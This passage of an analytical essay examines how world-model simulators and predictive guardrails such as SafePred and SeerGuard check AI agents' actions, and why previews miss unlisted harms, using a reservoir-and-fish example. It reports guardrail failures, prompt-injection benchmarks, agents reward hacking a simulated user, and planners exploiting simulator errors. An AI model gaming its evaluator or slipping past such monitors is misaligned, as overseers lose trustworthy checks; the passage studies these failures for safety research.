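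The third reply is the strongest, and it is a good reason to prefer a written world model to none. If the variables are in a document, a biologist can read it and notice that temperature is missing. But the document makes explicit only what its writers put in, which does not include the assumption that nothing else matters. The biologist needs outside knowledge to see that this assumption is false, and could have used the same knowledge to object to an ordinary preview.

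The team acknowledges that it may be impossible to write accurate models by hand for systems that interact directly with people, the economy or sensitive ecosystems, and that models learned from data can make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. It also acknowledges that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. The two dams are a similar case, because the laws of nature are the same in both valleys but the life in the water is different.

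Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch of a self-driving car includes monitors that check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and switch to a backup if they do not. At the dam, such a monitor would detect a leak that took more than 8 a day, but it would detect the cold water only if someone had put a thermometer in the river and a temperature limit in the software.

### The claim that survives

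The argument holds in the following form. Take a simulator with a fixed list of variables, a plan, and two states of the world that produce the same preview. If the plan does a particular harm in one of them and not in the other, no method that uses only the preview can give the right answer in both. Over many such cases, a preview can still change the odds of the harm, by the factor

P(preview | harm) / P(preview | no harm)

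The factor differs from 1 only if the harm is correlated with something the preview shows, and estimating it requires evidence from outside the simulator, such as a survey of rivers or a biologist's experience. A reviewer without such evidence has no reason to worry less about the fish after seeing a clean preview. This assumes that the simulator's output is limited to a fixed list of variables, since fish can appear in free-text output even if the simulator has no variable for them.

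## Simulators with no fixed list of variables

A language model asked what will happen if the dam releases 15 a day through its lower outlet may well answer that the water will be cold and could harm fish. No engineer had to give it a variable for temperature. It learned from a vast amount of text, some of it by fisheries biologists, and its answer can contain any sentence. The argument about the two dams therefore doesn't apply to it in the same form.

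Part of this still holds, because the answer still depends on what people type in. Suppose the operators of both dams submit the same description, covering the volume, inflow and outlets but not the river below. The model is then equally likely to give any particular answer for either dam, because the description omits that perch live below the northern dam but not the southern one. But it can write that someone should check for fish before releasing cold water, which is sound advice at both dams. A reviewer who follows this advice will reach the right decision at each dam, whereas a program that blocks every plan whose forecast mentions fish will wrongly block the plan for the southern dam.

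A simulator with no fixed list of variables can describe almost any effect of a plan, but it predicts far fewer effects than it could describe. For example, a short answer to a question about irrigation may leave out fish. If a program reads the answer, a mention of fish affects the program's result only if it has been instructed to check for harm to fish.

### How SafePred works

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. The agents operate a computer by clicking and typing. In the paper's opening example, an agent gets a project to run by changing the version of Python that the whole machine uses, which breaks other services that relied on the old version. The command looks like a harmless upgrade, so a check of the current screen alone would probably pass it.

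SafePred tries to catch such delayed harm in five steps:

1. A language model reads safety documents, extracts the rules, merges duplicates and writes them out as a list of policies. The designers add one general policy, that every action must serve the user's task.
2. When the agent proposes an action, a language model acting as a world model receives the action, a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and the policy list.
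3. The world model predicts in words how the screen will change. It also predicts what the action means for the rest of the task, for example whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can undo. It does not simulate the steps in between, because long simulations of a changing screen are unreliable.
4. It compares these predictions with the policies and names any that the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score.
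5. If the score is within a set threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise SafePred blocks the action and the world model explains the problem. The agent then revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In one case, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would enter the placeholder "password" as the real password, which would have broken a policy against arbitrary decisions and could have left the password in a log. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for a person to type the password.

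Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. On OS-Harm, which includes tasks where an agent may take harmful shortcuts, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The share of tasks the agent completed also rose, from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. On OS-Harm, SafePred used nearly twice as much text and took about three times as long.

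The evidence on delayed harm is thinner, although delayed harm is the main reason to predict. The team selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. The agent already complied in 41 of them (93.2%) without a guardrail, so the guardrail's improvement to 100% comes from three tasks.

### The policy list does the work of a variable list

Suppose the dam's operators install SafePred with policies that set a minimum volume, a maximum flow and a minimum supply for the farms. The planner proposes a release through the lower outlet, and the world model predicts that cold water will enter the river and may kill fish. The model then checks the plan against the policies and passes it, because none of them covers cold water or fish. Chen and colleagues' published prompt tells the model to give no guidance when it finds no violation.

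The general policy would not help, because a cold release that kills fish still achieves the task of supplying the farms. The policy did catch an agent that kept repeating a useless action and another whose attempted security fix would have broken the application, but in both cases the harm interfered with the task.

The instructions also shape the forecast. The prompt's questions about long-term effects are whether the action advances the task, blocks later steps or is hard to undo. Its list of safety-relevant changes includes permissions, exposed data and network requests. These are sensible things to check on a computer, but a model that checked only these at the dam might leave the river out of its forecast.

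The test results also depend on the list. The team extracted the policies for each benchmark from the paper that introduced it, and a language model judged whether the agent had complied with policies. A score of 99% therefore means that the agent rarely broke the kinds of rules SafePred had in advance, and it doesn't show how often the agent caused harms that no rule covered.

A policy list is much easier to extend than a variable list, though. Adding temperature to the reservoir simulator takes equations and weather data, while the rule "do not harm wildlife" is only four words and covers otters as well as perch. But broad rules are vague, and this one does not settle whether a release that kills three perch should go ahead. SafePred's main failures came when it could not distinguish real danger signs from harmless content on the screen, which Chen and colleagues trace to the quality of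 the policies. They warn that if a policy is ambiguous, what the system treats as harmful may differ from what was intended, even when its forecast is right.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to agents that operate phones. It rejects openly malicious requests at the start. Before each later action, it predicts the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. In a test with 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks, the published scores imply that one agent completed 43% of the high-risk tasks without SeerGuard and 13% with it. The share of low-risk tasks it completed fell from 42% to 34%.

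SeerGuard has no policy list that an operator can read and edit in the same way. Its definition of risk comes from ten broad categories and from labelled examples among its 148,000 training items. A comparison by Yu and colleagues suggests that predicting what will happen and recognising it as harmful are separate skills. Their starting model answered 70.2% of questions about the next screen correctly and recognised 63.7% of risky runs in a set of recordings. Training only on screen prediction raised the first figure slightly, to 71.4%, but lowered the second to 51.0%. Training on both prediction and safety gave 76.2% and 79.4%.

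### Whether forecasts make agents safer

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues examine each stage between a forecast and an action. They tested four agents on digital office work, with rules about access to tools and data, and on simulated household chores. Each agent worked under three conditions: without forecasts, with forecasts it could request and was free to ignore, and with a mandatory check that could block its actions.

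The table gives a safety score out of 100 for the digital tasks. For the chores, it gives the percentage of runs that achieved the goal and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Digital, no forecast | Digital, optional | Digital, compulsory | Chores, no forecast | Chores, optional | Chores, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
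| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Compulsory checks improved digital safety for every agent, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but clearly helped only one agent with the chores. Optional forecasts made little consistent difference, partly because agents often didn't ask for them. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for one during the chores, yet it scored 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. Whether the drop came from chance or from the offer of a tool, differences of this size can arise without any forecast.

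The compulsory checks also used 6.3 times as many tokens, the small units of text that language models process, on digital tasks and about 3.2 times as many on the chores. Some agents got less done. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash's task-completion score on digital work fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

One reason for the mixed results is that the forecasts miss risks. Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recordings of earlier runs, each cut off partway through, and asked whether the next action or a particular later one would be risky. Models with fairly high overall accuracy often missed many of the risky actions, which is easy to do when most actions are safe. If 10 actions in 100 are risky and a model flags only 3 of them, with no false alarms, it is 93% accurate but misses 70% of the risks.

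The forecasts generally got worse further ahead. For several models, the share of risks found dropped sharply in forecasts beyond the next action, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. The decline was not steady for every model, and the test covered at most six actions ahead on digital tasks and three on the chores. The delayed harms these systems are meant to foresee may take much longer to appear.

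### Telling the predictor what to look for

The same study offers the most direct evidence on unlisted harms, because it varied which safety rules the predictor received. In one condition, the predictor received the rules for the task at hand, and in another it received rules that the researchers had extracted from a training subset. For the chores, a third condition provided only general advice on home safety, such as checking that objects are stable. The scoring always used the full rules, so an action could count as a violation even if the predictor had not received the rule it broke.

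Predictors given extracted rules or general advice had high overall accuracy but were poor at finding risky actions and naming the rule involved, especially on the chores. Giving them the full rules could improve both, but how much depended on the model.

Each of these predictors was free to write about any hazard. Many household hazards, such as water near electricity, are common knowledge, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models seem to have needed someone to tell them what to look for. The digital tasks are harder to interpret because some of their rules are conventions that nobody could guess, such as which records a particular clerk may open. Even the condition with general advice cannot measure performance on unlisted harms, because the benchmark scores only harms listed in advance.

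A system can mention a hazard and still fail to act on it. In one household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug near a live power strip. The check blocked the pour, and the world model's output included advice to switch off the strip, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the output mentioned the live strip but described the hazard as manageable and rated the risk at 0.45. This was below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

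The researchers also replaced the world model's explanations with irrelevant sentences while keeping its verdict on whether the action was risky. For Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score on digital tasks rose by 3.5 points, although task completion fell by 10.5. The same change lowered the safety score of Gemini-3.7-Flash. The verdict seems to have provided most of the protection, at least in the Qwen system. A system that uses only the verdict gains little from the world model's ability to write about anything.

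### Language models trained as simulators

A model can also be trained specifically as a simulator, as an alternative to using a general-purpose language model. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two fairly small models to predict the text that an environment returns after each action. The predictions exactly matched the real response more than 98% of the time in text versions of household tasks and school science experiments, about 78% of the time in a simulated online shop, and 49% of the time for a collection of software tools.

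The researchers also let agents work entirely inside the learned simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. For household tasks, the replays succeeded 96% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. For the online shop, they succeeded 67% as often, mainly because the simulator could not reproduce the shop's varied search results. When the researchers started one agent's simulation from real search results, its relative success rate rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

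Training a model for this kind of accuracy can make it worse at finding side effects. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the environment's own text, so training rewards the model for mentioning only what that text mentions. A language model trained on records from the reservoir software would learn to report volume and flow, and a true remark about fish would count as an error. Training can therefore limit the model to the software's list of variables, even though its output is still free text.

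Li and colleagues point out that the text may leave out part of the real state, such as what is in a closed drawer. For the household and science tasks, they gave the simulator a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see, so someone who knew those things had to supply it.

Such simulators can still prevent mistakes. In the online shop, paying ends the task and cannot be undone. When agents had to simulate the payment first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success, all seven did better. With up to two checks, one agent's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, though most gains were much smaller. Success meant buying what the user had asked for, an outcome the simulator had learned to predict.

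What a simulator reveals also depends on what the planner asks. A planner at the dam that asks only whether the farms will get enough water may get a good answer but learn nothing about the river. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) describes a robot that opens a window to let out smoke and does not foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill. A free-form simulator could describe that outcome if someone asked what else might happen. But when Qian and colleagues gave simulators to nine models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, the models tended to use them to confirm guesses they had already made, not to find possibilities they had missed. In the game and robotics tasks, access to the simulator lowered the average success of most agents, even though it was an exact copy of the environment.

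### What a camera can show

Video world models take an image of a scene and a robot's planned movements, and generate a predicted video of what the robot will do. Their output is a fixed list of numbers, the colours of the pixels, but nobody has to list the objects in advance, so a pair of scissors can appear in the video even if the model has no variable for scissors.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team looked for unsafe behaviour by editing images of a robot's table to add hazards, then generating videos of what the robot's control program would do. The simulated robot shut a laptop lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop, and touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. Real robots did the same when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. This is good evidence that a video can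 show a harm for which the simulator has no variable. But the team had added the hazards deliberately, so they knew roughly what to watch for.

Other harms don't change the picture. Water at 10°C looks like water at 20°C, and a poisoned drink can look like a safe one. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) notes that, to a distant camera, a robot hand can look the same whether it is not touching a cup, holding it lightly or gripping it hard. That paper adds touch sensors to the robot's fingertips to tell these cases apart. Force can be partly visible, since a soft object bends when pressed. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model can detect contact, follow changes in force and recover its amount.

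Movement can reveal some hidden properties. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) uses a simulated world in which a finger pushes an object whose mass and drag do not affect its appearance. While the object glides freely, its speed v obeys

m × (rate of change of v) = −γmv

where m is the mass and γ the drag coefficient. The mass cancels, leaving

v(t) = v(0)e^(−γt)

If γ is 0.5 per second, the object has 37% of its starting speed after two seconds, whether it is light or heavy. A video of the glide therefore reveals the drag but not the mass. Learning the mass requires observing a push, preferably one of known force.

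Hidden mass can be inferred because it affects visible motion, a form of the feedback described earlier. Water temperature, however, doesn't change how a release looks. Its effect would appear only if the simulated video ran long enough to show dead fish floating past the camera and the model had learned what cold water does to fish.

A video model may fail to reproduce a physical property described in the prompt if the first image does not show it. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) tests for this failure, which it calls physical property blindness. For example, the prompt may describe a thick liquid, but the generated video shows it pouring like water.

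Objects also drop out of the simulation when the camera cannot see them. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tested video models by interrupting the view of a process, for instance by turning off the light or moving the camera away. The models continued the process correctly less than 10% of the time, and in some, a falling ball stopped until the camera returned. *LiveWorld* (2026) addresses this with a separate record of the world that keeps updating what the camera cannot see. Designers of such a system have to choose what goes into the record, much as they would choose variables.

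Text may sometimes be better than video for predicting physical outcomes. *The Flip Test* (2026) asked models to predict physical outcomes from pairs of real images, where random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. A model that looked at the images and answered in text got 87.3% right and beat the best video model. Video models improved when the prompt stated the outcome, but they still made mistakes when showing it.

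### Agreement with real robots

Researchers usually check video simulators by running several control programs both in the simulator and on a real robot, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of success rates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six control programs, each tested in 90 sessions, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88. The Gemini Robotics Team, which ran more than 1,600 real trials in total, found 0.86 when it compared one program under different conditions, such as a new background or an unfamiliar object.

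These are strong results for choosing between control programs, but a high correlation does not mean that the predicted success rates are right. If the real rates are 80%, 60% and 40% and the simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the correlation is exactly 1. The Gemini team's simulator predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Measured real rates are also imprecise when there are few trials. PlayWorld used 20 real trials per program, so a program that succeeds half the time could easily score 40% or 60%.

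Other simulators are too optimistic. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the video models used for comparison sometimes showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. Additional training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator instead of a real robot. The program that scores the videos can also be too optimistic. *RoboWorld* (2026) found that an AI judge occasionally scored videos as successes or near-successes when the scene had hardly changed.

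A simulator can also predict how often a robot succeeds without predicting how it fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real robot. Models with matching success rates for a control program did not necessarily show the same kinds of failure, or switch from success to failure under the same conditions. This was true even of the model that tracked success rates best. How a robot fails often matters more to a reviewer concerned about safety than how often it fails, but a success rate counts dropping a cup the same as knocking over a kettle.

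None of these comparisons measures side effects. A robot that puts the cup in the right place but scratches the table counts as successful both in the video and in reality, so the scratch would go uncounted even if the two agreed perfectly.

### What silence about fish is worth

The case for open-ended simulators is that they may include variables nobody specified, which a simulator with a fixed list cannot do. The reservoir program's output will never include fish, however often anyone runs it, but a language model's output may, and better models and broader questions can make that more likely. A language model also brings in knowledge that previously had to come from outside the simulator, such as what a biologist knows about cold water. In this respect, the limit in the two-dam argument no longer applies.

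A disadvantage of simulators with no fixed list of variables is that their remaining limits are harder to state. A language model has no written list in which a biologist could notice a gap. If its forecast does not mention fish, the model may have predicted no harm to them, or the forecast may not have covered them.

Suppose that 20% of similar releases kill fish, and that a language model's forecast mentions the danger in 70% of harmful cases and 20% of harmless ones. The chance of harm is then 47% if the forecast mentions the danger and about 9% if it doesn't. Now suppose that someone shortens the prompt to ask only about irrigation, and the forecast mentions fish in 10% of harmful cases and 3% of harmless ones. A forecast that doesn't mention fish now lowers the chance of harm only from 20% to 19%, though it looks the same to the reviewer as before.

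The reservoir program has no variable for fish, so a run without a warning about them always leaves the chance of harm at 20%. For a language model, reviewers need tests of that model with that prompt, on cases where someone has checked what happened to the fish, to learn how much a run without a warning should change the chance. Until someone has done those tests, the language model is the better source of warnings, but a run without one should reassure a reviewer no more than a run of the reservoir program does.

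## What happens when plans are chosen by their simulated score

The reviewers of the two dams each received a single plan. A planner can instead generate many plans, run each one in the simulator and submit the one with the best score. If a harm that the preview doesn't show tends to come with whatever raises the score, reviewers will see harmful plans more often than if the planner picked plans at random.

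Suppose the dam's planner scores a plan by the water it delivers to the farms over ten days, at up to 15 a day. The engineers have added a rule to the simulator that the upper outlet can draw the reservoir down only to 60. The reservoir starts at 100 and receives another 100, so the upper outlet alone can deliver 140, or about 138 after evaporation. A plan that also uses the lower outlet can deliver the full 150. It scores higher for the extra 12 and loses nothing for the lower outlet's cold water, because the simulator doesn't model temperature. An engineer drafting one plan by hand might have accepted 138, but a planner that tries thousands of schedules will almost certainly submit one that uses the lower outlet.

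### The best of N plans

The link between score and harm is often looser than this, and a correlation can describe it. Let s be a plan's simulated score and h its hidden harm, both measured in standard deviations from the average plan. If both follow a normal distribution and their correlation is r, then

h = rs + √(1 − r²) ε

where ε is a standard normal number unrelated to the score. The planner chooses the plan with the highest s, which has no effect on ε, so the expected harm is r times the expected highest score. The last column of the table gives the chance that the harm exceeds 2, which might be the level at which fish die.

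| Plans compared | Expected best score | Expected harm, r = 0.3 | Expected harm, r = −0.3 | Chance that harm exceeds 2, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | −0.97 | 14% |

When r = 0, selection adds no harm, however many plans the planner tries, and when r is below 0, selection reduces the harm. When r = 0.3, selecting from ten plans produces nearly half the expected harm of selecting from a thousand. In this model, a reviewer who knows r and a plan's score can calculate its expected harm without knowing how long the planner searched. With r = 0.3, a plan that scores 3.24 has an expected harm of 0.97 whether the planner found it on the first attempt or the thousandth.

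A plan with more hidden harm can still be better overall if its score is high enough to compensate. If one unit of harm cancels k units of score, the expected net value of the chosen plan is (1 − kr) times the expected best score. With r = 0.3, searching improves the plan on average if k is 2 and makes it worse if k is 5. Searching further increases the average gain or loss.

This regularity depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. Optimising the measure does little damage when the errors are normally distributed, but when extreme errors are much more common than extreme successes, the higher-scoring of the top options can have worse results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal, as they would if fish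 died mainly under the most productive plans.

### Why score and harm might be correlated

One reason for a positive r is that the score and the omitted quantity draw on the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what can follow when an objective leaves out some of the quantities that share resources. The result applies to previews because a score computed from a simulator's variables cannot include anything the simulator does not represent.

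In this model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each one. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states of the world are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum. A robot receives an objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. It changes the world gradually and raises the objective as far as the constraint allows.

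If the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little further, use the freed resources for something in the objective, and score higher.

The main theorem concerns how much the person loses. It requires that, for any utility level u, the possible states with at least that utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. It also requires the minimum of an ignored attribute to be low enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes utility below u, whatever u is. The proof has four steps:

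1. Call the possible states with utility of at least u acceptable. Because they form a compact set, one of them has the highest objective.
2. From that state, take a little from an ignored attribute and give it to an attribute in the objective.
3. The new state is possible and has a higher objective than any acceptable state.
4. The robot keeps raising the objective towards its upper limit, so it eventually passes the best acceptable state. Utility is then below u.

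Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks online content. The attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. If these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility is 16. As the system shifts resources towards the objective, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If the system continues until the ignored attributes reach 0, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each and utility falls to 14.1. Utility cannot rise and then fall in this way under the normal model. The loss is limited here because attributes cannot go below 0, so the theorem guarantees disaster only when the minimum is low enough.

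At the dam, the farms and the fish compete only when deliveries are near the limit. The planner can raise deliveries to 138 without using any cold water, so score and harm may be uncorrelated among ordinary plans. Every unit beyond 138 has to be cold water from the lower outlet. An analyst who estimated r from ordinary plans could therefore get zero and be badly wrong about the plans the planner submits.

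### Remedies and later results

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is a robot that keeps every ignored attribute constant, so that any gain in the objective is a gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Impact measures are designed to limit such effects, but they cannot respond to a variable that is missing from the state.

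Another remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. This achieves nothing in the worst case, because a robot that wastes resources can do enormous damage before the first revision, and the safest choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can do better by choosing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of the constraint used up. In the content example, an attribute with value x has sensitivity 1/(2x). The sensitivities of revenue and engagement start at 0.5 and the others at about 0.07, so the original objective is the right one to begin with. When all four attributes reach a value of 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop. Small steps of this kind guarantee improvement. If the robot must also leave ignored attributes alone, and the person chooses the most and least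 sensitive attributes each time, the process leads to the best possible state.

But the person has to see the whole state and know what matters in it. At the dam, that means watching the fish as well as the volume and flow.

Economists had long before studied a similar problem, in which employees neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this work to AI agents with a fixed budget of effort. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two equally valuable qualities, and the value from each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is 5 and 5. If the evaluation covers only one quality and the agent gives the unmeasured one half as much weight, it chooses 8 and 2, and total value falls from 4.47 to 4.24. This conclusion is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, because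 the neglect is certain but the loss can be small. Wang and Huang add that the agent neglects an unmeasured quality less when effort on a measured one also improves it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the worry to any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. They calculate that such an objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's wishes before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. Here p is the highest chance that an agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D measures the gap between a safe result and the result of pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. If a safe result is worth 0.5, the unrelated objective yields 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is 2.3 and the bound is 2.3 million bits. That is under 300 kilobytes, which is too little to be an obstacle.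 The argument for catastrophe requires prohibitive amounts, so it depends on the paper's guesses that specifying one outcome may take terabytes and that a safe objective has to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

### Scores that are too high

Choosing the plan with the highest simulated score also tends to make that score too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose ten reservoir plans would all really deliver 140, and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will appear to deliver about 143 on average, because the highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations.

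Ben-Haim (2019) sets out the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, comparing the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Since the estimate for the truly best option is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option must, on average, be either too high or exactly right.

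The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they initially gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 the following year. The effect also shrinks when the estimates share errors. All the dam plans run through the same simulator, so a wrong evaporation fraction shifts most of their scores together and favours none of them very much.

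The optimizer's curse arises because the error in a plan's score is part of the score, so the two are correlated. If true values and errors are independent and have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71. A hidden harm such as dead fish, by contrast, correlates with the score only if something in the world connects them, such as a shared resource.

The curse also leaves evidence, because the farms receive less water than the preview showed. Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as noisy and combining it with the analyst's prior expectations, which lowers high scores. If those expectations were the same for every plan and all the estimates are equally noisy, this corrects the forecast without changing which plan scores highest, so it does not help the fish.

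### Plans that exploit a learned simulator

A planner may also find actions whose outcomes a learned world model badly mispredicts. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that optimisation often produces actions unlike those in the training data, and that the model's prediction errors are large for such actions. The optimizer's curse can arise from ordinary noise in the scores of a few options, but here the search can move towards actions that score well because of particular faults in the model.

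*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one behaviour above another that is actually better. The paper proves that when an agent can adjust its behaviour continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all behaviours correctly or ranks them all equal. These ranking reversals may be tiny, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a reversal larger than a chosen size. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01 and the largest tolerable reversal is 1, the agent can safely plan 11 steps ahead. Making the model four times as accurate extends this to only 21 steps.

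Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often plans succeed as the search continues. In one task, an agent must go through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the world model rates best, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The team ran the plan from every round in the task's own simulator, which served as reality. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the outcomes predicted by the world model kept improving. The final plan failed on 64 of the 122 problems that some round had solved.

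The model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance. The team traced the fault to the training data, in which the stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%.

Tian and colleagues also found a fix that doesn't require changing the model. A small network estimates from the predicted states which actions would have produced them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from these estimates. This raised success to 76%, compared with 52% for keeping actions within the range of the training data and 61% for penalising disagreement among five models.

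Exploitation is not always this severe. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that the team tested, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost at most 8%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual results on one task, probably because its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all the planners overestimated their results by similar amounts, and found no evidence that its main optimiser exploited the model more than random sampling did.

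Training in a simulator can also be worthwhile despite the simulator's errors. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained robot control programs in a learned video simulator and tested them on a standard set of simulated tasks. The original program succeeded 48.7% of the time, and two existing training methods raised this to 56.8% and 60.9%. The team's own method, which reduces the reward for a success in the simulated video when a second model rates the video as unreliable, raised it to 63.7%.

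Agents can also exploit language models that simulate users. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards by learning that user's quirks, while its real competence declined.

In all these experiments, the planner or agent fell short of a goal that someone was measuring. At the dam, the planner achieves its goal, but the fish die. Preventing the planner from exploiting the simulator's errors would make it deliver water more reliably, including through the lower outlet.

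### Limited search, familiar plans and harms that fall with the score

If too much optimisation causes the damage, the planner could search less. Karwowski, Bai and Griffin (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimising an imperfect reward often helps up to a critical point and then hurts, and derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, some limited amount of optimisation does better than acting without any information, even when the objective contains very little information about what the designer wants.

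These results are a good reason to limit the search, but someone has to find where to stop. Tian and colleagues found the stopping point by executing the plans and counting successes, and the dam's operators would have to count fish. Where no turning point exists, searching less reduces the benefit in the same proportion as the harm. In the normal model with r = 0.3, going from 1,000 plans to 10 cuts the expected harm from 0.97 to 0.46 and the expected score from 3.24 to 1.54.

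A penalty for unusual plans can protect a variable that nobody has listed. If the dam's operators have always used the upper outlet in summer, a planner penalised for departing from their practice will tend to use it too, even though neither the simulator nor the penalty includes temperature. The penalty has to apply to the choice of outlet rather than to the simulated volume. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) develops a version of this idea for rewards that correlate with the true goal under existing behaviour. It proves that optimising a suitable lower bound prevents the agent from pursuing the reward at the expense of the true goal.

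This is probably the most useful of the simple defences, because past practice can reflect knowledge that nobody wrote down. But it does not protect the fish if the operators have used the lower outlet for decades. It also discourages improvements, such as a new schedule that would be better for both the farms and the river.

In some domains r is negative, and searching harder improves the omitted quantity. A planner that minimises the fuel used by delivery vans will usually also reduce exhaust fumes, even if its simulator has no variable for air quality. Economists call two tasks complements when effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes when it makes the other harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) relates this distinction to AI objectives. Fuel savings and clean air are complements over most of the range of scores. But the sign of r can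 change among the best-scoring plans, for instance if the last few litres of savings come from sending every van down a narrow street past a school.

In any domain, analysts have to estimate r from plans with measured real effects. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 85 such plans for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. These should include high-scoring plans if the estimate is to apply to the plans the planner chooses.

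## Can reviewers tell that something is missing?

Analysts can measure how a plan's score relates to fish deaths only if they think to consider fish. Reviewers who haven't considered fish might still notice that a preview is incomplete, and perhaps estimate how much it leaves out, even if they can't name any of the missing harms.

### Unawareness

A reviewer who has never thought to ask whether perch live below the dam has a more basic problem than one who wonders but lacks the information to answer. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this problem as lacking the conception. Economists call it unawareness and have found it surprisingly hard to describe mathematically.

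Their usual model of knowledge starts with a set of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which the fish die. In each state, a person considers certain states possible, and knows an event if it happens in all of those states.

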